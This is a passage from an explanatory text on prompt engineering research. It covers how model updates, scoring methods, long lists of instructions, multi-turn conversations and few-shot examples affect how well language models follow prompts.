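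Stating the criteria does not remove the risk. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of six model lines the same two prompts for grading how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. With a prompt that set out the criteria and asked for a grade, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade in 55.8% of cases on one test set, but GPT-5 mini did so in only 35.6%. The same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt had the model answer a list of questions about the passage first. Some newer models had become too strict in applying the criteria, or gave too much weight to one of them. A prompt's author therefore can't tell from a new model's general quality whether a particular prompt will work better with it.

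Averages can also hide losses. Agreement with the human grades nearly doubled on some tests between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet Yu and colleagues measured a regression rate of 6.7%. They always took the most probable output. When they ran five Gemini models three times each, the scores varied by less than 0.1 points, so random variation cannot explain the larger changes.

Random variation is harder to rule out in smaller tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a manual test of one set of prompts on several Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript where others wrote Python, and some added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed the model, but two runs of an unchanged model can also differ.

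### Scoring errors and human readers

Much of the evidence on prompt wording comes from benchmarks with one correct answer, and some of the measured fragility may come from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt wordings each. They scored the answers both by standard automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the options, and with a language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models changed greatly across wordings under automatic scoring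 but was nearly constant when the language model judged the answers.

This criticism applies directly to the results of Pecher and colleagues, who scored models by label probabilities and by searching for the label in the text. On both accounts, though, the model often could do the task, and the score did not reflect this because the prompt did not secure the expected form of answer. Whether an answer in an unexpected form counts as a failure depends on who or what receives it. A person who asked which animal does not lay eggs is as happy with "dogs" as with "B", but a program that accepts only a letter will reject the word, so for the program's author the form of the answer is one of the requirements.

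Human annotation by Hua and colleagues still showed more sensitivity to wording than their averages suggest. The annotators judged answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some wordings and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay level while single answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out. If a model gets one question right only under wording A and another only under wording B, its accuracy on those two questions is 50% under either wording, although whether it gets each one right depends entirely on the wording.

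Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate these effects. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question across wordings

Their brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. In the example with two questions, it is 100%. Across the models they tested, it was as high as half, but they ran each prompt only once, so some of that may be random variation. They also tested two strong models of 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the worst of several paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points on average and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. With typing errors and misplaced spaces, they lost 6.49 and 9.32 points. A strong model can therefore be nearly unaffected by paraphrasing and still do worse when the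 prompt contains small errors that most readers would barely notice.

People also interpret instructions somewhat inconsistently. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger gave people and five open models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive a text is and identifying the emotion it expresses. Ten people answered each combination of wording and text, and nobody saw more than one wording of the same task. The researchers measured how far the distribution of answers to each reworded instruction diverged from the distribution for the original, with 0 meaning the two were identical.

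The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but most of the figure for people is probably noise, because groups of ten people differ by about that much anyway. The divergence for people hardly depended on the change. Adding "or" to the list of labels for offensiveness gave 0.31, and replacing the labels with a different set gave 0.33 to 0.35. For models, adding "or" gave at most 0.10, and a finer set of labels gave 0.35 to 0.57. Across all the changes, the standard deviation of the divergence was 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people.

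Statistical tests found that new labels shifted people's answers, as expected, since changing the labels changes the question. A shift in a model's answers under new labels is therefore weak evidence of a defect. Typing errors and reversed label order also shifted people's answers in some cases, but generally less than they shifted the models' answers. The comparison with people does not explain this extra sensitivity in the models, at least for these tasks and for open models that are now old.

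Neither objection explains much about the shifts in unstated requirements. The checkers that Yang and colleagues used accept any phrasing of a visa warning, so a rigid scoring rule cannot account for a missing one. The Bamberg participants chose from a list of labels, so their answers do not show how consistently people would fill the gaps in a request for a travel plan. The evidence on unstated requirements is also limited to synthetic prompts and to models from 2024 and early 2025. Later models may guess more of what an author wants, but an improvement in one release may not carry over to the next.

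## Why longer instructions and clarifying questions only partly help

A prompt writer who can't rely on a model's defaults can state every requirement in the prompt or have the model ask about what is missing. In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues tested longer prompts by varying how many of a task's 20 requirements the prompt stated. When it stated only one, models met that requirement 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the health and lesson-planning tasks, compliance fell from 95.0% to 78.5%. That is still well above the 59.5% for unstated requirements on those two tasks, so a long list of requirements is usually better than leaving out one the model doesn't guess.

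But with an average of 85%, few answers meet every requirement. If GPT-4o met each of the 19 requirements independently 85% of the time, it would meet all of them in about one answer in 22 (0.85¹⁹).

### Conflict and neglect

Some of the loss occurs because requirements conflict. Yang and colleagues counted two requirements as conflicting if stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5 points, and found this in 11.4% of pairs. Conflict did not explain other losses, such as Llama becoming 63.9 points less likely to mention whether transport was available, and GPT-4o becoming 81.3 points less likely to use analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute these cases to neglect, since a model overlooks a requirement more easily in a longer list. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports a similar drop in programming. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the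 time when that was the only style rule, and 20% when there were five others. For Claude 3.5, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

An author can settle a conflict between two requirements by ranking them, but ranking does not stop a model from neglecting a requirement. To separate conflict from neglect, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models random sets of up to 20 instructions. They drew these from 22 instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in valid JSON" (a data format) or "use at most 50 words". With one instruction, the models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, the rate was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

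Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. About 12% of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than expected from their separate failure rates. For example, Claude never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible. Anand and Chattaraj did not screen out impossible pairs, so no model could have complied fully with many of the longer sets, which partly explains the steep fall.

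Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, did screen them out. She tested 15 models on sets of up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. If failures are independent, the chance of meeting all k rules is the product of the separate chances:

P(all k rules) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. The average association between pairs was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Models also became less likely to follow each individual rule as the list grew, with each added rule lowering the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. The chance of following every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

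If a model's failures to follow different rules are nearly independent, prompt writers can't avoid them by choosing rules that go well together. Having the model plan before writing made no difference in Vasileva's tests. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two rules.

### How far newer models have moved the limit

Models have improved fastest at following the simplest kind of instruction. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It found that they included all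 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included 99% of a list of 5,000.

Requiring a particular word puts little constraint on the rest of the text, whereas a rule about the number of sentences affects all of it. In Vasileva's tests, each added rule reduced the pass rate, as a share of its initial value, twice as much for rules about structure as for rules about words. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) combined both types, asking for essays with a set length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and with lists of required and forbidden words. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 met all of them in 93.8% of its essays. The share fell to 75.0% with 20 rules, 23.8% with 40 and zero with 80. The other four models also reached zero or nearly zero at 80 rules, whether Eliav wrote the rules as a list, a table or prose.

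These results are compatible with Arize's because Arize measured the share of words included, while Eliav measured the share of answers without a single mistake. A model that independently met each of 80 rules 95% of the time would meet all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. Following 95% of the rules may be enough for a product description, but if one rule requires a legal notice, the author needs to know which 5% the model missed. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably follow longer lists.

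Prompts in real products are also harder to follow than lists of words. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working AI agents, with an average length of 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely, according to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of such tests. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

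Kutomanov also points out that the way researchers check answers can inflate the models' scores. In *When Instructions Multiply*, 65.7% of answers met all ten instructions when a language model judged them, but only 21.3% did when a program checked them. A person agreed closely with the language models that Yang and colleagues used as checkers, so any inflation in their results is probably much smaller.

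### Choosing which requirements to state

Yang and colleagues automated the choice of which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's defaults, as follows:

1. Give each of the n requirements a switch rᵢ, which is 1 if the prompt states the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Any prompt then corresponds to a setting r = (r₁, …, rₙ).
2. Write the prompt for one setting, run the model on 30 sample inputs, and check the outputs against all the requirements, including the omitted ones. The average compliance is the score f(r).
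3. Use the scores so far to choose a promising new setting, and repeat.
4. After nine prompts, keep the one with the highest score.

With 19 requirements, each either included in the prompt or left out, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations, far too many to try. The search therefore uses the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a standard method of Bayesian optimisation. It divides the combinations tried so far into better and worse ones, estimates how often each requirement is included in the two groups, and proposes a combination more typical of the better group. Checking the omitted requirements is essential because it shows which ones the model meets by default.

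Yang and colleagues compared this search with three other optimisers, starting from prompts with 19 requirements and using Llama 3.3 70B. The first two in the table are general-purpose tools. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt without running it. COPRO tries out different wordings, guided by a language model that rates from 1 to 10 how well the outputs follow the prompt. The third is a version of COPRO that uses the researchers' separate checks for each requirement instead of that rating.

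| Prompt | Code explanation | Trip advice | Product descriptions | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 299–342 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 664–1,233 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 207–351 |
| COPRO with separate checks | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 220–337 |
| Search for the best subset | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 147–187 |

The subset search raised compliance by 3.8 points on average and, by Yang and colleagues' count, shortened the prompts by 41–45%. It dropped 77.0% of the format requirements, compared with 52.8% of all requirements, which fits the earlier finding that models guess format best. COPRO with separate checks raised compliance by 5.8 points. It kept most of the requirements but merged related ones and ordered them more logically.

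The general-purpose optimisers improved results on two tasks but worsened them on trip advice. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback on individual requirements. A single rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether the visa note or the weather warning is missing. However, on code explanation, ordinary COPRO came within 0.2 points of the version with separate checks when the researchers let it try 60 prompts, which made the costs equal. Detailed feedback therefore seems to make the search more efficient, but a general optimiser can nearly catch up if it tries enough prompts.

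The subset search also improved scores unevenly, by 8.7 points for product descriptions but only 0.7 for trip advice, where scores varied by about 4 points from prompt to prompt. Each requirement the search drops then depends on the model's default behavior, so the prompt's author has to keep checking the dropped requirements and repeat the search for each new model.

Rewriting a long list of instructions may help less as models improve. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group a set of instructions, merge those that overlapped and note which took priority when they conflicted. On sets of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no reliable effect on Sonnet 4.6. They suggest that a stronger model works out this structure for itself as it reads the list.

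### Training people to write requirements

All these optimisers work on a list of requirements that somebody has already written. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in their approach, requirement-oriented prompt engineering (ROPE), helps people write a more complete list. They asked 30 people with little experience of writing complex prompts to reproduce working applications, such as a game of Connect4 or a trip adviser, by writing a prompt. Each score was the average of the percentage of an expert's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the wanted features that appeared in what GPT-4o produced from it.

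Half the participants, the ROPE group, spent 40 minutes writing requirements for a Tetris game and an email proofreader. A chatbot hinted at missing or wrong requirements, and the software showed what a game built from a faulty requirement would look like. The control group watched a 20-minute video on prompt engineering and then practised on the same two tasks with ChatGPT. On new tasks, the ROPE group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group's rose by 0.7 percentage points.

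Ma and colleagues then ran the participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular automatic optimiser. This raised the control group's gain to 7.3 points, well short of the ROPE group's. The optimiser added some requirements that most users would want, such as a message for a tied game, but it never added unusual ones, such as crossing out the winning cells, to any of the 51 prompts that lacked them. When the researchers ran the prompts on the reasoning model o3-mini, the ROPE group's gain grew to 23 points and the control group's to 2. The better model followed the stated requirements more closely, so a fuller list of requirements improved its output more.

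Even after training, the average score was only 41%, and the study was small. Participants could also identify the requirements from a working example. The trip adviser's author has no such example and must think of the visa rule unaided. The experiment does not show whether training helps with that.

### Supplying the details one at a time

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models cope with this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, school mathematics and summarising. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes him to have 60. In the split version, a language model playing the user first asks how long it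 will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. It gives the other facts in later messages, at most one at a time, in an order that suits the conversation.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in three forms: the original, the split version, and a single prompt listing all the pieces as bullet points. Scores with the bullet points averaged 95.1% of those with the original, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. When the pieces arrived over several messages, scores were 39% lower than with the original, even though a conversation ended in success as soon as one of the model's attempts was correct.

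Most of the damage was to reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and compared the 90th-percentile score with the 10th. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even when the models always chose the most probable token, the gap was still about 30 points. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated as much as the others. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

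One cause is early guessing. Suppose the user has mentioned the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, but not the melting. A model that replies now will answer three hours. Once the user adds that 8 snowballs melt every hour, the answer should change to 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed full solutions too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers. In the formula for the probability of an answer, the model's own mistaken replies are part of the text that conditions the next one, which may be why this is hard to undo.

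Repeating the user's messages helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when the instruction was split across several turns. Restating all the earlier pieces at each turn raised the split score to 65.3, and restating every piece in a last message raised it to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when a single prompt listed the same pieces, without the earlier conversation. A user who has worked out the details in a long exchange may therefore do better to start a new conversation with all of them in one prompt.

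The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better. But the simulated users were more helpful than many real ones, because they eventually supplied every fact the task needed.

### When a model asks

Real users may not volunteer the missing facts, so the model has to notice the gap and ask. Researchers have studied this mainly in software engineering, where an agent that misreads a vague request can write a lot of useless code. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) studies agents that interact with users to fill in underspecified software tasks, and Yang and colleagues cite it among studies in which models struggled to detect ambiguity in requests. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions about such tasks, partly to reduce the burden on the user.

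Clarifying questions use up the user's patience. If the trip adviser asked a yes-or-no question about each of its eleven unstated requirements, the user might have to answer eleven questions before seeing any cities. Ma and colleagues warn that a model that always asks about vague instructions soon becomes tedious, so it needs a way to choose which gaps to ask about.

A model can't ask about a gap it doesn't detect, and a strong default makes a gap hard to detect. Ma and colleagues describe a Connect4 game whose author wants X and O as pieces. If the prompt doesn't mention this, the model draws the usual circles, and nothing about the task seems to be missing. They call such requirements "unknown unknowns" for the model. The AM-Bench results are consistent with this explanation, since agents usually carried on when only a constraint was missing. Ma and colleagues suggest that models should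 also state how they interpreted a request so that the user can catch wrong assumptions, but they note that a model may still leave out the point the user cares about.

Sometimes nobody is there to answer a model's clarifying questions, for instance when a program sends thousands of product descriptions through the model overnight. In other cases, the person present doesn't know the answer. A traveller can tell the trip adviser about dates and budget, but only the prompt's author knows whether the company wants every answer to mention visas, and the author is not in the conversation. Questions about what the author wants are useful while the author is still testing the prompt, but of little use once strangers are using the product.

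The user may also not know the answer yet. With criteria drift, some requirements take shape only when the user sees bad output, so asking beforehand can't reveal them. A draft gives the user something to react to, but premature drafts also led the models astray in Laban and colleagues' conversations. It is therefore safer to use the draft to discover requirements, then write them into a fresh prompt.

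## What examples tell a model about the task

When a requirement is hard to put into words, a prompt's author can show it with examples instead. The shop's few-shot prompt never defines urgency, but its three labelled emails rule out any definition that ranks a question about a catalogue above a website that is down. An example is therefore evidence about which task the author means. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, determines how far each example should shift a model from one reading of the task to another, though real models follow it only roughly.

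### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this idea to language models. One of their prompts has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 then gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nothing in the prompt asks for a nationality. To predict the next word of a web page, a model has to work out what kind of page it is, and biographies typically go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. The two examples make that pattern the most likely one. As a formula:

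p(y | x, D) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

Here D is the set of examples, x the new input, y a possible answer and h a candidate task, such as "give the nationality" or "give the occupation". The probability of an answer is an average over the candidate tasks, in which each task counts in proportion to its probability given the examples. That weight comes from Bayes' rule:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(x₁, y₁ | h) × … × p(xₖ, yₖ | h)

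The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The prior, p(h), is the probability of task h before any examples, and it depends on the training data. Each further factor is the probability of one example if h were the task. The network needn't contain a separate step for this calculation. Xie and colleagues call the inference implicit because it follows from predicting text well.

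Their proof that this works rests on four main assumptions:

1. Each training document comes from one hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a biography, which governs how the text continues.
2. The model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly.
3. The prompt's task is one of the concepts behind the training text.
4. Each example favours the right concept strongly enough to outweigh the oddity of the prompt, since in ordinary text "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German".

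Under these assumptions, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

As an invented example of how the formula works, suppose a prompt contains film and restaurant reviews, each labeled 1 or 0, and no instruction. The reviews labeled 1 all praise films, and those labeled 0 all complain about restaurants, so the labels fit two tasks, sentiment (1 for praise) and topic (1 for films). Suppose the prior is 0.7 for sentiment and 0.3 for topic, and 5% of labels are wrong. A label then has a probability of 0.95 if it fits the task and 0.05 if it doesn't.

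| Examples in the prompt | Weight of "sentiment" | Weight of "topic" | Probability of "topic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 16 that fit both tasks | 0.7 × 0.95¹⁶ | 0.3 × 0.95¹⁶ | 0.30 |
| The same 16 and one that fits only "topic" | 0.7 × 0.95¹⁶ × 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.95¹⁶ × 0.95 | 0.285/0.320 ≈ 0.89 |
| The same 16 and two that fit only "topic" | 0.7 × 0.95¹⁶ × 0.05² | 0.3 × 0.95¹⁶ × 0.95² | 0.99 |

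Examples that fit both tasks multiply both weights by the same factor, so the odds stay at 7 to 3 whether the prompt has sixteen or a thousand. A single review that praises a restaurant but is labelled 0 multiplies the odds in favour of "topic" by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the next review praises another restaurant, the probability that its label is 1 is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 without that example and about 0.15 with it.

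### How far real models fit the account

The formula describes an ideal. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a model matches the Bayesian predictor if it is arbitrarily powerful, its training has reached the optimum and it generalises almost without error. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of a real model into two parts:

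error = distance from the ideal predictor + remaining uncertainty about the task

Better training reduces only the distance. The remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the model and shrinks as the prompt provides more evidence. In the review case, even an ideal model assigns "topic" a probability of 0.3 until the prompt includes a separating example. A more capable model therefore can't make up for ambiguous examples, unless its prior happens to match what the author wants.

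Real models also violate some consequences of the formula. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the order of the examples should make no difference. But when Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same four examples. The models failed on tasks from concepts that were absent from their training. In some settings they did worse with a few examples than with none, perhaps because of the prompt's unusual layout. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate another consequence, the martingale property. If a Bayesian predictor gives the label 1 a probability of 0.68, its prediction after one more example, averaged over the possible examples using its own probabilities, must still be 0.68. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction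 of an example's effect than to its size.

An instruction adds one factor to the formula, the probability of that wording given the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) studies instructions whose wording never appeared with the intended task in training. Its example is "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but mostly "undo" in the code that models train on. Under further assumptions, the paper proves that enough examples overcome such an instruction, because the instruction contributes only one factor while each example adds another. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the competing task hardest to tell apart from the right one.

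### When two features fit equally well

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (January 2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues tested the review case on two versions of GPT-3, the base model and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained 16 examples whose labels fitted two features equally well. The researchers then gave the model 1,200 test texts for which the features pointed to different labels, such as praise for a restaurant, and counted how often its label matched each feature.

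With reviews, both models usually followed sentiment. Text-davinci-002 did so on 92.4% of the test reviews when the source of the review (film or restaurant) also predicted the label, and on about 98% or more when the other predictor was something superficial, such as length or the final punctuation mark. The models differed when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the genre of the text predicted the label equally well, the base model followed the logical relation in only 11.5% of cases and text-davinci-002 in 65.9%. Neither model clearly preferred either feature in a task about toxic comments. Which feature a model prefers thus depends on its training as well as on the task, so the same ambiguous examples can produce different behaviour after a change of model.

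Si and colleagues also changed the prompt in four ways to move the models towards the less favoured feature. They replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only that feature, replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", added an instruction describing the feature, or followed each example with a sentence explaining its label. The table gives the share of test reviews on which text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature instead of sentiment.

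| Intended feature | Original prompt | Eight separating examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 49.5% |

The results for source are close to the Bayesian ideal, but those for punctuation are far from it. With a 5% error rate, eight separating examples should multiply the odds by 19⁸, or about 17 billion, enough to overwhelm a prior of one in a million. But the model's behaviour hardly changed, perhaps because it gave the punctuation rule almost no prior probability or did not detect the feature at all. Explanations worked best for punctuation, perhaps because they described the feature next to every example. For the base model, instructions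 did not help on average, while separating examples raised the share that followed the less favoured feature by 18.6 points.

In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues showed people and models 20 of their two-feature sentences one at a time and gave the correct label after each, again without naming the feature that decided it. An ideal Bayesian learner guesses until the examples show which feature decides the label, then makes no more mistakes. Each sentence after the first has an even chance of showing this, so the probability that both features still fit after n examples is (½)ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 16 after five.

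Text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, some of whom may have been tired or distracted, but all the models did much worse than the ideal learner. Fine-tuning the base GPT-3 on just 272 ambiguous sets of examples, built on other features, brought it up to the level of text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous examples gave no improvement, so the ambiguity was necessary for the gain. After 20 examples, even the best models often couldn't name the deciding feature, although they applied it well, so asking one of them to describe the task would have been a poor way to check a prompt.

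The models in both studies are long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

### How much the labels matter

It seems obvious that the examples in a prompt need correct labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found otherwise. They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. To find out what else the examples contributed, they then removed other parts in turn:

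| What the examples show | What replaced it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label for each input | Random choice from the same labels | Loss of 0–5 points |
| Kind of input | Sentences from an unrelated collection | Loss of 3–16 points in most set-ups |
| Set of labels | Random English words | Loss of 5–16 points when the model predicted the label from the text |
| Format of input and label | Inputs alone or labels alone | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

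The Bayesian account can explain why random labels have little effect. If 16 examples are randomly given one of two labels, about half the labels fit "1 means praise" and the rest fit "1 means complaint". The odds therefore stay near the prior, which strongly favours the ordinary reading. The texts and the label words still show that the task is about sentiment, which may also be why adding examples to Pecher and colleagues' bare prompts made the results more stable.

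Min and colleagues warn that the effect varies. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of a model with 6 billion weights by nearly 14 points. They did not test open-ended writing, which has no fixed set of labels to choose from.

Larger models do learn from the labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that praise was labeled "negative", but scored the answers against the correct labels. A model that follows such examples should score below 50%. Text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores hardly changed. The researchers also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", which lowered small models' scores much more than large models'. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning "foo" and "bar"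 but less likely to follow reversed labels. With reversed labels, the base models scored as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never scored below chance.

Later small models do not reliably adopt reversed labels either. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B eight reversed examples, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.4% without examples to 48.4%. That is about chance for two labels, so the model neither kept the usual meaning nor took on the new one. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, adds no evidence because it counts answers that match both the correct label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

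A model cannot do some tasks from prior knowledge alone. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on two such tasks, inferring an unknown arithmetic operation and matching invented words to real concepts. Models did well on both when given examples but performed at chance without them, so the examples must have supplied the mapping.

In stronger models, consistent examples can override known facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 prompts, each based on a false rule in a subject such as physics or history. Each prompt gave several examples that followed the rule, then a question that the rule would answer wrongly. The wording hinted that the rule was, for instance, somebody's personal theory, but no prompt called it false. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in 49.6% of cases and followed the false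 rule in 40.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed it in 81.9%. The examples had more influence than the statement of the rule. In the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of correct answers (among answers that fitted either the false rule or the correct one) by 29.8 points, while removing the statement raised it by 7.5.

Li and colleagues count following the false rule as an error. This is debatable, since someone who puts several consistent examples in a prompt usually wants the model to follow them. But if the shop's examples consistently misjudge one kind of email, a strong model may well repeat the mistake, so prompt writers can no longer rely on the 2022 finding that wrong labels do little harm.

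### Every shared feature counts

Examples of open-ended work have no short labels. A sample itinerary for the trip adviser shows its author's taste in hotels, but also a length, a layout, a tone and a kind of traveller. Like labels, all of these are evidence about the task, whether or not the author chose them deliberately.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prompt contains three sample itineraries, all bulleted lists. If the author did not care about layout, each itinerary would have a one in three chance of being a list, and the chance of three lists would be 1/27. If the author required lists, the chance would be 1. A prior of 0.1 for "lists are required" then rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/27) = 0.75. With six lists it reaches about 0.99. In the review case, more examples of the same kind left the odds unchanged because both tasks predicted the labels equally well. Here the narrower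 task predicts the examples better, so each further list makes it more probable. Similar examples narrow the task in this way on every feature they share.

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies length as one such feature. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses other accidental overlaps, such as English-Japanese word pairs that would also be correct as English-Chinese pairs. Similarly, the example "menu: menu" fits both copying the word and translating it into French. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines how such ambiguous examples affect a model's internal signals. One prompt was meant to elicit a product's maker, but one of its examples, "Hwasong-6: North Korea", also fits the country of origin. Compared with clear examples like "Gmail: Google", the ambiguous ones weakened the signals for the maker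 and activated those for the country. This is consistent with the model giving weight to several tasks at once.

The form of the examples can also influence which interpretation a model prefers. When either colour or shape could define a category, people generally assume that shape does. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that models that process both images and text mostly favoured shape more when the examples were images than when they were text.

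Tamkin and colleagues describe a case where the shared feature could do practical damage. A company asks a model to write commands that create online storage for its users. Both examples in the prompt happen to have Japanese names and place the storage in a data centre region in Japan. For a user with another kind of name, the prompt's author might want the same region or a local one, and the examples fit both. Text-davinci-002 did not always choose Japan, and it chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with, say, a Greek name and the Japanese region made the model almost perfect on other Greek names. But the author must first notice the coincidence, which Tamkin and colleagues say would be very hard to spot in long commands with many settings.

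## Two senses in which a prompt can overfit

Developers call it overfitting when a model treats a coincidence in the examples, such as the Japanese region in Tamkin and colleagues' storage commands, as part of the task. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if training fits its weights to accidental features of the training data as well as the real pattern, so it does worse on new data from the same source. People use the term for two different problems with prompts.

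A prompt overfits to its examples if they improve the model's results on similar inputs but worsen its results on other inputs the author meant the task to cover. This happens because the model infers too narrow a task from the examples. A prompt can also overfit through selection, when the author tries several wordings or sets of examples and keeps whichever scores best on a few test cases. The chosen prompt then works better on those cases than on the rest.

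| Fault | What adapts | To which data | Where results fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting in training | The model's weights | The training data | New data from the same source |
| Overfitting to examples | The model's answers, with fixed weights | The examples in the prompt | Inputs unlike the examples |
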